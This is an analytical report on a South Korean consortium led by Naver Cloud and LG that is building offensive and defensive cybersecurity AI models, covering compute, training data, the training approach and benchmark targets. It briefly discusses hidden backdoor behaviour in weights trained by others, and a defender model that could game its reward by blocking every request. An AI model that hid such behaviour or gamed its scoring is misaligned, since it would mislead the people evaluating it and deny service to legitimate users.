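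### Chips and budgets

The state's support is 256 Nvidia B200 chips, in 32 servers of eight, for ten months from September. Naver Cloud keeps them after the first five months only if the government is satisfied with the interim evaluation in February 2027. According to 박, field trials are scheduled for June and the final evaluation for July.

Bang estimates that the support is worth 20 to 30 billion won (roughly $15 million to $20 million). The number of chips seems to follow an existing programme rather than a calculation of what a security model needs. In January, NIPA was already planning to provide 256 GPUs to each of four projects for industry-specific foundation models, according to Digital Today. This is still more than ordinary users of the state's chips can get. A 2025 call for projects set a limit of 128 B200s each, according to Asia Economy.

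The government bought more than 13,000 GPUs with about 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget in 2025. It placed them in the data centres of Naver Cloud, Kakao and NHN Cloud. The 256 GPUs for this project may or may not be among those at Naver Cloud.

Naver Cloud plans to use the 256 chips for post-training and data preparation. Later, consortium members will share the chips while they connect the finished models to their security products and run trials. Sung Nak-ho, who leads AI technology at Naver Cloud, told 장 that the company would not divide the chips among start-ups to train their own models.

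Naver Cloud is contributing 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, to the main training of its model. That is seven to ten times the estimated value of the state's contribution, although the two estimates may use different methods. The government's threat to withdraw its chips is therefore weaker than it looks, because Naver Cloud could probably afford to continue alone if the evaluation went badly. The smaller members would suffer more, since they would lose the chips they need for trials.

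The government has separate budgets for related work. 장 reports that it had secured 50 billion won for a training base for cybersecurity AI. As of September, it also planned to spend 55 billion won in 2027 on developing technology for an "AI Cyber Shield Dome" and 70 billion won on services that help small and medium-sized companies respond to AI threats, but both amounts still needed the National Assembly's approval. 장 does not describe any of the three budgets as a grant to the consortium. The two 2027 amounts alone are at least four times the value of the chips, so the security model is a fairly small part of what the government intends to spend on AI security.

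The consortium may receive more support. The ministry was considering this in July, and by September it was planning a follow-on project for 2027 to improve the model and spread its use in industry.

### Why Naver Cloud left the sovereign model project

In August 2025, the ministry selected teams led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and the game company NC for the sovereign model project, according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), a report in The Korea Times. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, after the first evaluation. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. Naver Cloud did not meet a separate requirement that the technology be original.

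The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains what the ministry meant by this. A team had to train its model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. The model also had to be free of outside licences that might limit South Korea's control over it, and the team had to be open about what it used and comply with open-source licences.

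Naver Cloud did not meet the first of these requirements. It had used open-source encoders for video and audio, which convert pictures and sound into numbers that a language model can process. The encoders carried no licence restrictions, but the ministry required teams, at a minimum, to start from newly initialised weights, or parameters. This means discarding the values learned in another developer's training and learning new ones from the team's own data. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an existing open model should have made demonstrable efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them.

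Naver accepted the decision. It could have appealed within ten days or applied again for a place the ministry was about to reopen, but it said it would do neither. Its executives have since said that the country needs a model it can use in a crisis without relying on foreign ones. They said Naver Cloud would train its model from scratch, without using a checkpoint (weights saved from an earlier training run).

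The January decision is only modest evidence against Naver Cloud as a developer of security AI. The encoders handled pictures and sound, whereas a model for finding vulnerabilities works mainly with code and logs. A foreign government also could not have switched the encoders off once Naver Cloud had downloaded them. There is still a reasonable security argument for the ministry's rule, because weights trained by others may contain hidden behaviour that is difficult to find by inspection. Such behaviour would be a serious weakness in a tool that guards government networks.

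The ministry does not seem to have applied the full January standard to the security project. It asked for a model based on South Korea's own AI technology and models, but let applicants choose the method, and the reported criteria do not mention newly initialised weights. In August LG planned to fine-tune EXAONE, so it evidently did not think it had to start from scratch. A looser rule fits Bae's original plan, which was to adapt sovereign models that had already passed the test of independence. LG had passed that test, but Naver Cloud had not. By training from scratch, Naver Cloud could also meet the stricter standard for its own model, but the ministry has said its reviews will assess whether the team reaches its goals and how innovative the results are.

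## How the models are to be trained

The consortium is building two models, and both should have about 700 billion parameters by the end of the project. Naver Cloud is developing one from its HyperCLOVA X line, which focuses on defending systems. LG AI Research is adapting EXAONE for the other, which focuses on attacking them, including finding vulnerabilities. In July, Bae spoke of fine-tuning models that South Korea already had. Only LG's model follows that method, as Naver Cloud says it is training its model from scratch.

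### Collecting and preparing the data

In early September Naver Cloud said it had about 830 terabytes of raw security data. It had identified some 700 terabytes of this as potential high-quality training data and had begun checking whether it was usable, 장 reports. Twenty-two members of the consortium had said they were willing to supply data. In *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive*, Han (2026) gives the number as 21 and says Naver was working with them to secure the 830 terabytes, so Naver may not yet have had all of the data.

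Naver Cloud and LG CNS are contributing records from their own operations. Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026) also names Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, KEPCO KDN, the Financial Security Institute, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information and LG Uplus. These five organizations work in power, finance, research and telecommunications.

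The security companies hold more specific material. Wins Technet told 김 that, besides the firewall records it had already promised, it would include information linking the different records that several devices make of the same attack. It also plans to extract the characteristic behaviour of attacks from raw packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Other records show how each malicious program got in, what it did inside the system and what damage resulted. Naver also plans to use the internet addresses and domains that attackers have exploited, and the histories of servers that distributed or relayed malware.

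The volume of this data is a poor guide to its value, because security logs are extremely repetitive and some of the raw data may be program files or captured network traffic. The consortium will probably train on a small fraction of it. At four bytes per token (the short pieces of text, a few characters each, that language models process), 830 terabytes of plain text would come to about 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion.

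Getting to that fraction takes several steps. Suppose the server behind the city office's certificate site recorded these lines one night:

```
02:14:07  account 8831  certificate 1041  sent
02:14:08  account 8831  certificate 1042  sent
02:14:09  account 8831  certificate 1043  sent
```

Cleaning and filtering would remove duplicate and damaged lines, along with much of the day's ordinary traffic. An analyst could then label these three lines as one account collecting other people's certificates, and note the missing ownership check as the cause. Structuring would put the time, account, request and outcome into standard fields, so that the record has the same format as one from another company's firewall. Tokenisation would turn the record into numbered pieces that a model can process. Sampling would set how often each kind of record appears in training. Attacks are rare in real logs, so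 training data in the natural proportions would contain almost nothing but normal activity.

Labelling is likely to be the slowest of these steps. Nobody can annotate hundreds of terabytes by hand, so the consortium will probably have AI models propose labels and experts check a sample. That may be one reason Naver Cloud has reserved some of the state's chips for data preparation.

### Personal data and secrets

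Logs like these contain personal data, and records from a nuclear operator may contain secrets. Wins Technet has described the most specific safeguard of any supplier. It says it de-identifies the data it collects during attacks. In the example, it could replace account 8831 with the same random code on every line. The model could still learn that one account took three certificates in three seconds, but the training data would not identify the account's owner.

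Some details are harder to replace, such as an attacker's internet address. It is often the most useful part of a record, but it may belong to a resident whose home router the attacker has taken over. Removing names also does little to protect secrets, such as how a power company's control network is laid out.

According to Financial News, Naver Cloud also points to its experience with encryption and isolation under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, the state's certification scheme for cloud services used by public bodies. Those measures protect data while the company stores and processes it, but not once a model has learned from it, because language models sometimes reproduce rare strings from their training data, such as a password or an internal address. The consortium plans to publish the finished models, and it could not remove a secret from copies others had already downloaded.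 The filtering before training therefore has to catch nearly every secret, and suppliers with the most sensitive records have good reason to ask how well it works before handing them over.

### Two models and two starting points

Kim Jin-hwi of Naver Cloud said two models are being built because it would be hard to reach the security goals in ten months with only one. 장 reports that Naver Cloud and LG AI Research will not completely fix the models' roles, and that after the project they intend to develop models that can handle both attack and defence.

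Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small component that sends each token to only a few of them. A model with 700 billion parameters might use 40 billion for any one token, so training and running it takes much less computation than a model of the same size that uses them all. It still needs enough memory to hold all 700 billion parameters.

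Naver Cloud plans to have a model of about 300 billion parameters ready for the interim evaluation in February 2027, with the 700-billion version to follow. It has not explained how it will build the larger model. It could enlarge the smaller one by copying and retraining its experts, or pre-train the larger one separately. LG starts closer to the final size, since its model in the sovereign model project already has 750 billion parameters.

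LG is probably starting its half of the work from that model or its successor. Han describes additional training and fine-tuning on top of LG's "third-generation proprietary AI foundation model". South Korean outlets writing in English often call the sovereign models "proprietary", so the phrase may refer to the version LG is preparing for the third round of that project. If so, LG is doing almost exactly what Bae proposed. LG's model is also meant to find vulnerabilities, which is part of the attacking side that Bae put first.

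Naver is taking a different approach. Press reports describe its model as based on HyperCLOVA X, while Naver Cloud says the model uses no existing checkpoint. Both statements can be true if the company reuses HyperCLOVA X's design, software and general training data but not its learned parameters.

LG's approach is quicker and cheaper, but its model will inherit EXAONE's weaknesses as well as its skills. Training a model heavily on one field can also weaken its skills in others, so developers usually mix general text into the new data.

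Training from scratch gives Naver Cloud control over everything the model learns. The company can include security data from the beginning, choose a tokeniser that handles logs and addresses well, and meet the standard of independence that it missed in January. However, the model has to learn ordinary language and programming before the security data is much use. A serious mistake in the data or settings can waste weeks of a project that lasts only ten months.

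Naver Cloud reduced this risk by beginning pre-training on its own chips before the project formally started. It plans to use the time saved to improve the models and test them in the field.

### What the chips can do

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) lists three sets of chips for the consortium: 4,000 B200s from Naver Cloud, 256 B200s from the state, and 256 H200s, an older Nvidia model, from LG. LG's chips will train EXAONE. 장 names LG AI Research as their source and the Electronic Times names LG CNS, but the difference matters little to the work.

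A rough calculation shows what each set is good for. The arithmetic available for training is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the number of seconds. For 30 days on the two sets of B200s this gives:

```
Naver: 4,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.30 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.0×10^24 operations
State:   256 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.30 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.5×10^23 operations
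```

The speed, 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, is roughly Nvidia's rating for the B200 in the 16-bit number format common in training. The 30 per cent utilisation is an assumption. Chips spend much of their time exchanging data, and mixture-of-experts models require more of this than other designs. Assuming 20 or 40 per cent instead would lower or raise the results by a third.

A common rule of thumb for converting operations into tokens is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Naver Cloud has not announced how many parameters will be active, so the table assumes 20 billion for the 300-billion-parameter model and 40 billion for the 700-billion-parameter one. These shares are similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The table also assumes a peak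 speed of 10^15 operations per second for the H200.

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Tokens for the 300-billion model | Tokens for the 700-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud, 4,000 B200s | 7.0 × 10^24 | 58 trillion | 29 trillion |
| State, 256 B200s | 4.5 × 10^23 | 3.7 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| LG, 256 H200s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

If the 700-billion-parameter model were trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, Naver Cloud's cluster could finish pre-training in about 15 days. The state's chips would take about eight months, but the consortium is guaranteed them for only five. Those chips could pre-train the 300-billion-parameter model in about four months, leaving a month for everything else before the interim evaluation.

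Real training takes longer than such estimates suggest, because developers run experiments first and restart after failures. Naver gave a similar figure when it built the cluster in January, saying that a large training run that took about 18 months on its earlier equipment would take about a month and a half, according to ZDNet Korea. Pre-training a model of this size by February therefore looks feasible for Naver Cloud, provided the data is ready. It could not use all the data it has collected, though, because reading 700 terabytes of text once, at four bytes per token, would occupy the whole cluster for about six months with the larger model.

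By the same arithmetic, LG's route takes little computation. If LG trained a 700-billion-parameter model further on 100 billion tokens of security data, which would be a large specialised collection, its 256 H200s could finish in under four days. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 150 times as much computation.

Post-training suits the state's chips for similar reasons. The chips could fine-tune the larger model on 10 billion tokens of worked examples in about four hours. Reinforcement learning, described below, is more demanding because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, but this work is easy to divide among the chips. A server of eight B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the 700-billion-parameter model takes up half of that, so each of the state's 32 servers could generate attempts with its own copy. Updating the parameters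 needs far more memory than running the model and would occupy many of the servers at once.

### Learning from experts and from practice

After pre-training, a model can write code and discuss it, but it has had little practice at pursuing a goal through dozens of steps. Naver Cloud intends to teach this first by training the model on records of how security experts solved problems in real attacks and defences. Sung Nak-ho told 장 that even with a very good environment for reinforcement learning, someone first has to demonstrate how to solve a complicated problem.

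In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, usually in a simulated system. A program checks each result, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose finding a flaw takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If demonstrations raise its accuracy to 80 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in nine attempts, and training can then progress quickly.

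Failures are worth recording too, because hacking consists largely of trying tools that don't work and then trying something else. A tester examining the certificate site might spend an hour on the login page without result, then log in with an ordinary account and notice the certificate number in the request. The final report would mention only the number. Training on such reports would give a model many correct answers but no examples of how to move on from a failed approach. The developers have to mark which steps failed, however, or the model may learn to imitate the mistakes.

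Some evidence suggests that a small number of complete records can improve a model substantially. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning open models on 486 successful attempts at hacking exercises raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. This supports Sung's emphasis on demonstrations over bulk data. But the attempts came from other AI models, not human experts, which suggests that the consortium's human records may be less of a unique advantage than he thinks. Human records would matter most for problems that existing models can't yet solve.

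The consortium plans to train its two models against each other. In general terms, the attacking model would receive a copy of a system and look for a flaw and a route from it to something valuable. The defending model would read the system's logs and try to detect and block the attack. A checking program would establish what happened, for example whether the attacker obtained someone else's certificate, and training would adjust each model based on the result before the next round. As the defender improves, the attacker would have to find less obvious routes, which would give the defender harder cases to learn from.

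If the defender earned points only for stopping attacks, it could score perfectly by blocking every request, including those from residents who want their own tax certificates. The checking program therefore has to include ordinary users and penalise false alarms. The attacker is easier to score because it either gets the certificate or doesn't.

The models may also become good at beating each other and little else. Once the attacker finds a trick that the defender always misses, training does not push it to find another until the defender learns to stop the first. If both models learned from the same data, they may also share blind spots that a North Korean group would not have. Human experts can reduce this problem by designing new systems and attacks, and Sung said that members with hacking skills would create the test data and define the environments themselves. The field trials should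 help more, because the consortium intends to use their results in further development.

### From model to working system

Naver Cloud is developing the harness and tools alongside the training, and Sung described the finished product as a model combined with a chain of tools. The tools should also reduce false alarms. An agent that finds a possible flaw in the certificate site can try to exploit it on a test copy and, if the attempt fails, discard the finding before a person has to review it.

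Han says the harness also connects the two models in one workflow, in which one attacks, the other defends, and a further step verifies the results. This workflow differs from the training loop, where each round changes the models' parameters. In the finished system, the parameters stay fixed, and the defending model can act on what the attacking model finds in its tests.

A good harness can make up for some weakness in a model, and it is easier to improve at short notice than the model because changing it requires no training. Theori, a member of the consortium, has experience building a harness and sells an "AI hacker" called Xint that looks for vulnerabilities in its customers' systems.

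Naver Cloud has the means and a commercial motive to continue at its own expense without the state's chips. Watching network traffic or scanning software for flaws requires running a model every day, and Naver earns money when customers use its models and cloud. Sung told Han that viable security models would create demand for GPUs and cloud services.

### What a Mythos-class model would cost

Bae estimated that a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that the hardware would cost about 3.5 trillion won. That figure excludes electricity, staff and data. Lee reports that the ministry was trying to persuade other ministries and the finance authorities to spend that much.

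A Vera Rubin chip should train a model roughly two to four times as fast as a B200, depending on the number format. If so, 10,000 of them equal 20,000 to 40,000 B200s, which is five to ten times Naver Cloud's cluster and about 80 to 160 times the number of chips the state is lending the consortium. Naver Cloud is much closer to Bae's figure than the developers in the sovereign model project, which each have a few hundred GPUs from the state. In principle, Naver Cloud could do the same amount of arithmetic by training for five to ten times as long, but this would take years if Bae had even a few months of training in mind.

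The costs are harder to compare. Bae's estimate works out to 350 million won per chip, against 50 million for Naver Cloud's B200s. The higher price of newer chips is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, so his figure probably includes servers, networking and other equipment that the valuation of Naver's chips leaves out.

Bae did not explain how he arrived at 10,000, and Anthropic has not published what it used to train Mythos, so his number is best read as an order of magnitude. Buying the chips would not guarantee the result, since the leading American developers also have years of experience with reinforcement learning and the data it needs.

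### Whether a smaller specialist can match a larger generalist

Naver Cloud accepts that it can't match the resources behind the leading general models, but it expects to close the gap by concentrating on security. Sung said some much smaller models had already equalled large ones in a particular field, and that he would give up some ability in science and mathematics for high performance in cybersecurity.

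Some small models trained for security do match much larger ones on some tests. Kassianik, Saglam, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further on security text. According to their *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, the model matches the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on some security tests. These tests mostly measure knowledge, such as which category a vulnerability belongs to. Zhuo and colleagues provide better support for Sung, because their models had to carry out hacking exercises. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which is roughly twenty times larger.

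Both results somewhat overstate the benefit of specialisation, because the larger models in the comparisons were not the strongest of their time. Specialised skill may also fail to carry over to related tasks. Wang, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested agents on reproducing real vulnerabilities in *CyberGym*, a benchmark that LG has chosen for its attacking model. Models of 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to repair software solved at most 2 per cent of the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, solved about 12 per cent. Training in repairing ordinary bugs helped little with reproducing security flaws, although both depend on reading code closely.

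Developments in 2026 give less support to Naver's claim. If the security skill of Mythos comes largely from general ability, as Bae's remarks in July suggest, giving up mathematics may weaken Naver's model more than Sung expects. The leading developers also train their models for security. OpenAI offers versions of its large models for cybersecurity, and shortly before the consortium won the contract, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with improvements in cybersecurity and life sciences. A specialised South Korean model would have to compete with these.

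Consortium members differ widely on what it can achieve. A representative of Jiran Security told 김 that the goal was a "K-Mythos" on the level of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. LG's stated target for its attacking model is at least 80 per cent of the CyberGym performance of GLM 5.3, a general-purpose Chinese open model. LG's specialised model could therefore meet its target and still be worse than GLM 5.3 at finding vulnerabilities.

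## How performance will be measured

Bae named no test or score for the security model in July. The consortium has since chosen two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. CyberGym will measure how well LG's attacking model reproduces known vulnerabilities. ExCyTIn-Bench will measure how well Naver Cloud's defending model investigates attacks from logs. LG's target on CyberGym works out at about 68 per cent, while the best models scored about 84 per cent in August 2026. Neither benchmark measures false alarms, though whether a public body can use the results will depend largely on how many there are.

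### CyberGym

Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including the encryption software OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. The projects' developers had already fixed the flaws. The median task involves about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changed seven lines.

In the main version of the test, an AI agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, including its approximate location and cause. It must write an input, such as a malformed image file, that makes the program crash because of that flaw. A tool called a sanitizer monitors the program's memory use and stops the program with an error report if it reads or writes where it should not. The agent can see the result of each attempt and try again.

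The agent solves a task if its input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. The second condition shows that the input triggered the described flaw and not another. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

The tasks are much easier with a description of the flaw than without one. An agent using GPT-4.1 solved 9.4 per cent of them with the description and 3.5 per cent without it, according to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*. When the agent also received the crash location and the repair, it solved 17.1 per cent. Developers normally report results with the description, but Bae's main task for the security model, finding vulnerabilities, is closer to the test without it.

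CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. These are common and dangerous, but many flaws in public websites are more like the certificate site's missing ownership check. When that site hands over a neighbour's certificate, nothing crashes, because the program is doing what its code specifies. A high CyberGym score is only indirect evidence that a model can find such flaws.

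The test also doesn't measure whether the agent can repair a flaw or turn it into a working attack. Triggering a crash is often only the first step in an attack. Anthropic reports results from ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards using them to control the program.

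A newer test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the job by testing agents on finding, reproducing and repairing 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. It would fit Bae's description of the security model better, but the consortium has not mentioned it.

### How quickly the scores have risen

GPT-5 scored highest in Wang and colleagues' tests, with 22 per cent on a sample of 300 tasks. Scores have since roughly quadrupled. The table shows 2026 results alongside LG's target.

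| Model or system | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| NSFOCUS's agent system, using GLM-5.3 | 95.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% |
| Tencent's agent system, using GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% |
| **LG's target for its attacking model** | **67.6%** |

The figures for GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models come from the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) by Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

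Part of the rise since 2025 comes from easier test conditions. Wang and colleagues stopped each agent after 100 steps, while Z.ai set no time limit and used the model's highest reasoning setting. The software around the model also affects scores a great deal. GLM-5.1 solved 68.7 per cent of the tasks with Claude Code, a general programming tool, and 84.0 per cent in a system of several agents built by Tencent (2026). NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, gained about ten points over Z.ai's own result in the same way, and its system took first place on the public leaderboard in August. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) had announced first place for a system combining several models.

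방 (2026) reports in *숭실대 AI안전성연구센터 "MS와 버금 세계적 보안AI 개발"* that mneme, a multi-agent system from Soongsil University, was the first entry on the leaderboard from a South Korean research team.

The test's flaws and their repairs are also public and date from January 2017 to April 2025, so a model may have been trained on them. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in four models' success on flaws published before and after their training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 11.9 per cent of the older tasks and 12.5 per cent of the newer ones. This suggests that prior exposure did little to raise the scores of the 2025 models. But the security model will learn from a large collection of security records, and nearly every flaw in the test will probably be older than the end of its training data. The consortium would have to remove the test's flaws and repairs from that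 collection for the score to be a useful measure of the model's ability.

### ExCyTIn-Bench

The defending model's test is an investigation. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, whose systems run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attacks imitate real ones, including a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. Security monitors recorded the attacks and ordinary activity in 57 tables of logs, including records of logins, emails and devices.

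The researchers then linked each security alert to the accounts, computers, files and addresses that appeared in it. Two alerts are connected if they share one of these, so an investigator can follow a chain from one alert to another. A language model wrote questions that start at one end of a chain and have their answer at the other. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test. In most of the experiments, the agent had 25 steps to search the tables and submit an answer.

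Suppose an alert reports that account 8831 has downloaded hundreds of tax certificates, and the agent must work out which internet address hosted the page that stole the account's password. The agent might first find a suspicious login, then an email the account's owner received shortly before it, and finally the address behind a link in the email. The correct address scores 1 point. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the email, 0.16 if it contains the suspicious login, and 0.56 if it contains both. Each step scores 40 per cent as much as the step after it.

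The average score is therefore not the percentage of questions answered correctly. The highest average Wu and colleagues report is 0.606, for Claude Opus 4.5, followed by 0.582 for GPT-5.1. Both models date from late 2025, and the results do not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or GLM-5.3. The best model with published parameters, a version of Qwen 3, scored 0.302. An open model would need to double that score to match Opus 4.5, though open models have improved a lot since the study.

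Test conditions affect scores on this test as much as they do on CyberGym. GPT-4o scored 0.26 with basic instructions and 0.563 with worked examples and up to three attempts at each question. But the model tried again only when the scoring program showed that its last answer had fallen short, and an analyst investigating a real attack has no such feedback.

ExCyTIn-Bench is closer to daily security work than a quiz is, but each question supplies an alert and assumes that an attack took place. The agent never has to notice the problem, decide whether an alert is harmless, or block an attack in progress. Microsoft has since published CTI-REALM, a benchmark that tests how well agents write rules for detecting attacks.

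The existing alerts also help the agent. When Wu and colleagues removed them and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.26 to 0.213. With only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. A new kind of attack that triggers no alerts would be harder for the agent, and a better model would be most valuable in that case.

The logs come from Microsoft products, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle logs from South Korean firewalls or a power company's control network. A developer could also raise the score by training on the other 6,953 questions, which come from the same eight attacks.

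### What the targets amount to

LG aims for at least 80 per cent of GLM 5.3's performance on CyberGym. GLM 5.3 scores 84.5 per cent, so the target is at least 67.6 per cent. To meet it, the attacking model would have to solve about 1,019 of the 1,507 tasks, compared with GLM 5.3's 1,273.

A score of 67.6 per cent would be about 81 per cent of the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is slightly below what GLM-5.1, two versions older than GLM 5.3, achieved with a general programming tool. Whether the target applies to the model alone or to the model with the consortium's harness also makes a large difference. If the harness helped as much as Tencent's did, LG could reach 67.6 per cent with a model that would solve only a little over half the tasks when run in Claude Code.

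GLM 5.3 compares less well with closed models on harder tests. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4, against 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given up to six hours for each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, GLM 5.3 solved 130, Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. CyberGym no longer separates the leading models well, although they differ widely in their ability to build an attack. If LG's model reached 80 per cent of GLM 5.3's level on ExploitBench too, it would score about 44, little more than half of Fable 5's score.

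Even this comparison probably understates the gap to Mythos. Z.ai's figures for Fable 5 include answers from a fallback model, which takes over when Fable's safeguards block a request. Mythos 5 largely lacks those safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 is newer. A US government test also suggests that the GLM models trail somewhat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

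The defending model's target is harder to interpret. 장 says that Naver Cloud is aiming for "group 4" on a test he calls "msf-excytin-bench", but does not explain what group 4 means. Wu and colleagues break their results down by attack and do not sort models into groups, so the term probably refers to a tier in some other ranking based on the benchmark. Outsiders cannot judge how ambitious the target is until Naver Cloud publishes the score that group 4 requires.

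Members of the consortium have stated much higher ambitions elsewhere, including Jiran Security's "K-Mythos". According to 남, Jeon Eun-suk of LG CNS also said the final goal was performance comparable to Mythos, with GLM 5.3 as the practical yardstick during development. *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”* (박, 2026) reports that the consortium is aiming for 100 per cent of the leading global model's performance, and that Jeon wants to compete for first place in the world on the benchmarks.

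These statements are compatible if the lower targets apply to an earlier stage. 장 gives them when describing the interim evaluation in February 2027, and the higher figure may describe the finished models in July. Based on the August scores, "100 per cent" would mean about 84.5 per cent on CyberGym for a model with a general tool, while first place would require more than NSFOCUS's 95 per cent. Neither result would show that the model is in Mythos's class, because a system built on GLM 5.3 already leads the table even though GLM 5.3 itself is far behind Fable 5 at building attacks. The leading models will have improved again by July, so a target fixed to an August 2026 model will become less demanding each month.

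### Why false alarms matter

박 of the Electronic Times argued in September that the project should not be held to a lower standard just because its models are South Korean. Security products based on commercial or open models are already on sale, and he wanted the evaluation to compare the new models with existing commercial ones in the same environment. He said it should cover finding and confirming vulnerabilities, false alarms, and the analysis of attack and defence scenarios.

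In the same article, Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, said the project must decide whether its aim is to use a sovereign model or to build a security AI that can compete with the world's best. An evaluation for the first aim might only need to show that the model beats other South Korean models, but the second aim requires a direct comparison with the strongest foreign ones.

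An example shows why that comparison should include false alarms. Suppose a public body's software has 10,000 functions (small units of code), and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. An engineer has 80 hours to check a model's reports, and each report takes two hours. The table compares three imaginary models and assumes that the engineer cannot tell which reports to check first.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
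|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real flaws reported | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Share of sound functions wrongly reported | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Real flaws reported | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 499 | 50 | 10 |
| Hours needed to check every report | 1,034 | 136 | 48 |
| Real flaws confirmed in 80 hours | about 1 | about 11 | 14 |

A test that counted only the flaws found would rank A and B equal and C last. In practice, C is the most useful to this engineer, and A is nearly useless even though A correctly classifies 95 per cent of the sound functions. Because sound code is much more common than flawed code, a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

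The problem is worse for a model that watches a network. If the network records a million events a day, a model that wrongly flags one in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts and could easily miss a real attack.

A model that flagged everything as suspicious could still do well on both chosen benchmarks. Each CyberGym task contains a real flaw, and failed attempts don't lower the agent's score. Each ExCyTIn question concerns a real attack.

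The consortium's harness could partly remedy this by reporting a flaw only after demonstrating it, as CyberGym's method suggests. Demonstrated findings still need checking. When Wang and colleagues let agents search 431 projects freely, GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Many of the other crashes were presumably duplicates or already known. That ratio is manageable, but crashes are unusually easy to verify. To verify a missing ownership check, the harness would need information about who is supposed to see which certificate, and that may not be clear from the code.

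A fair comparison would give each model the same code, tools, time and number of attempts, and would include plenty of code without flaws. Running the comparison twice would help, first with every model in the same harness and then with each model in its developer's own harness. The first run would show whether Naver Cloud and LG had trained good models, and the second would show which complete system a public body should prefer.

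### Who will test the models

In response to such demands, the consortium is assigning the evaluation of performance and safety to universities and the Financial Security Institute. 장 reports that Naver Cloud also plans further checks by outside bodies such as the National Security Research Institute. Han says the consortium will submit its CyberGym and ExCyTIn results through a certification body, which he does not name.

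The universities and the Financial Security Institute have relevant expertise, but they belong to the consortium whose work they will judge. The institute is also supplying training data. If records from the same source appeared in a test, the models could score well because they had memorized them. The National Security Research Institute backed the consortium's bid but is not a member, and the ministry's review committee is separate from both the consortium and that institute. A certification body could confirm that the consortium ran the tests properly, but that would not make up for gaps in the tests.

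The consortium could fill some of the gaps by building a test from material its members already have. The test could mix the flaws that Theori's Project Canopy found in school systems and the e-government framework with sound code from the same systems. This would be more relevant to public bodies than a test based on memory errors in open-source programs. The consortium would have to keep the test material out of the training data and let an outside body run the test. It could then run the same test on foreign models that can be hosted on South Korean servers, to compare them directly without sending the code abroad.

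## Use in public bodies and the year-end deadline

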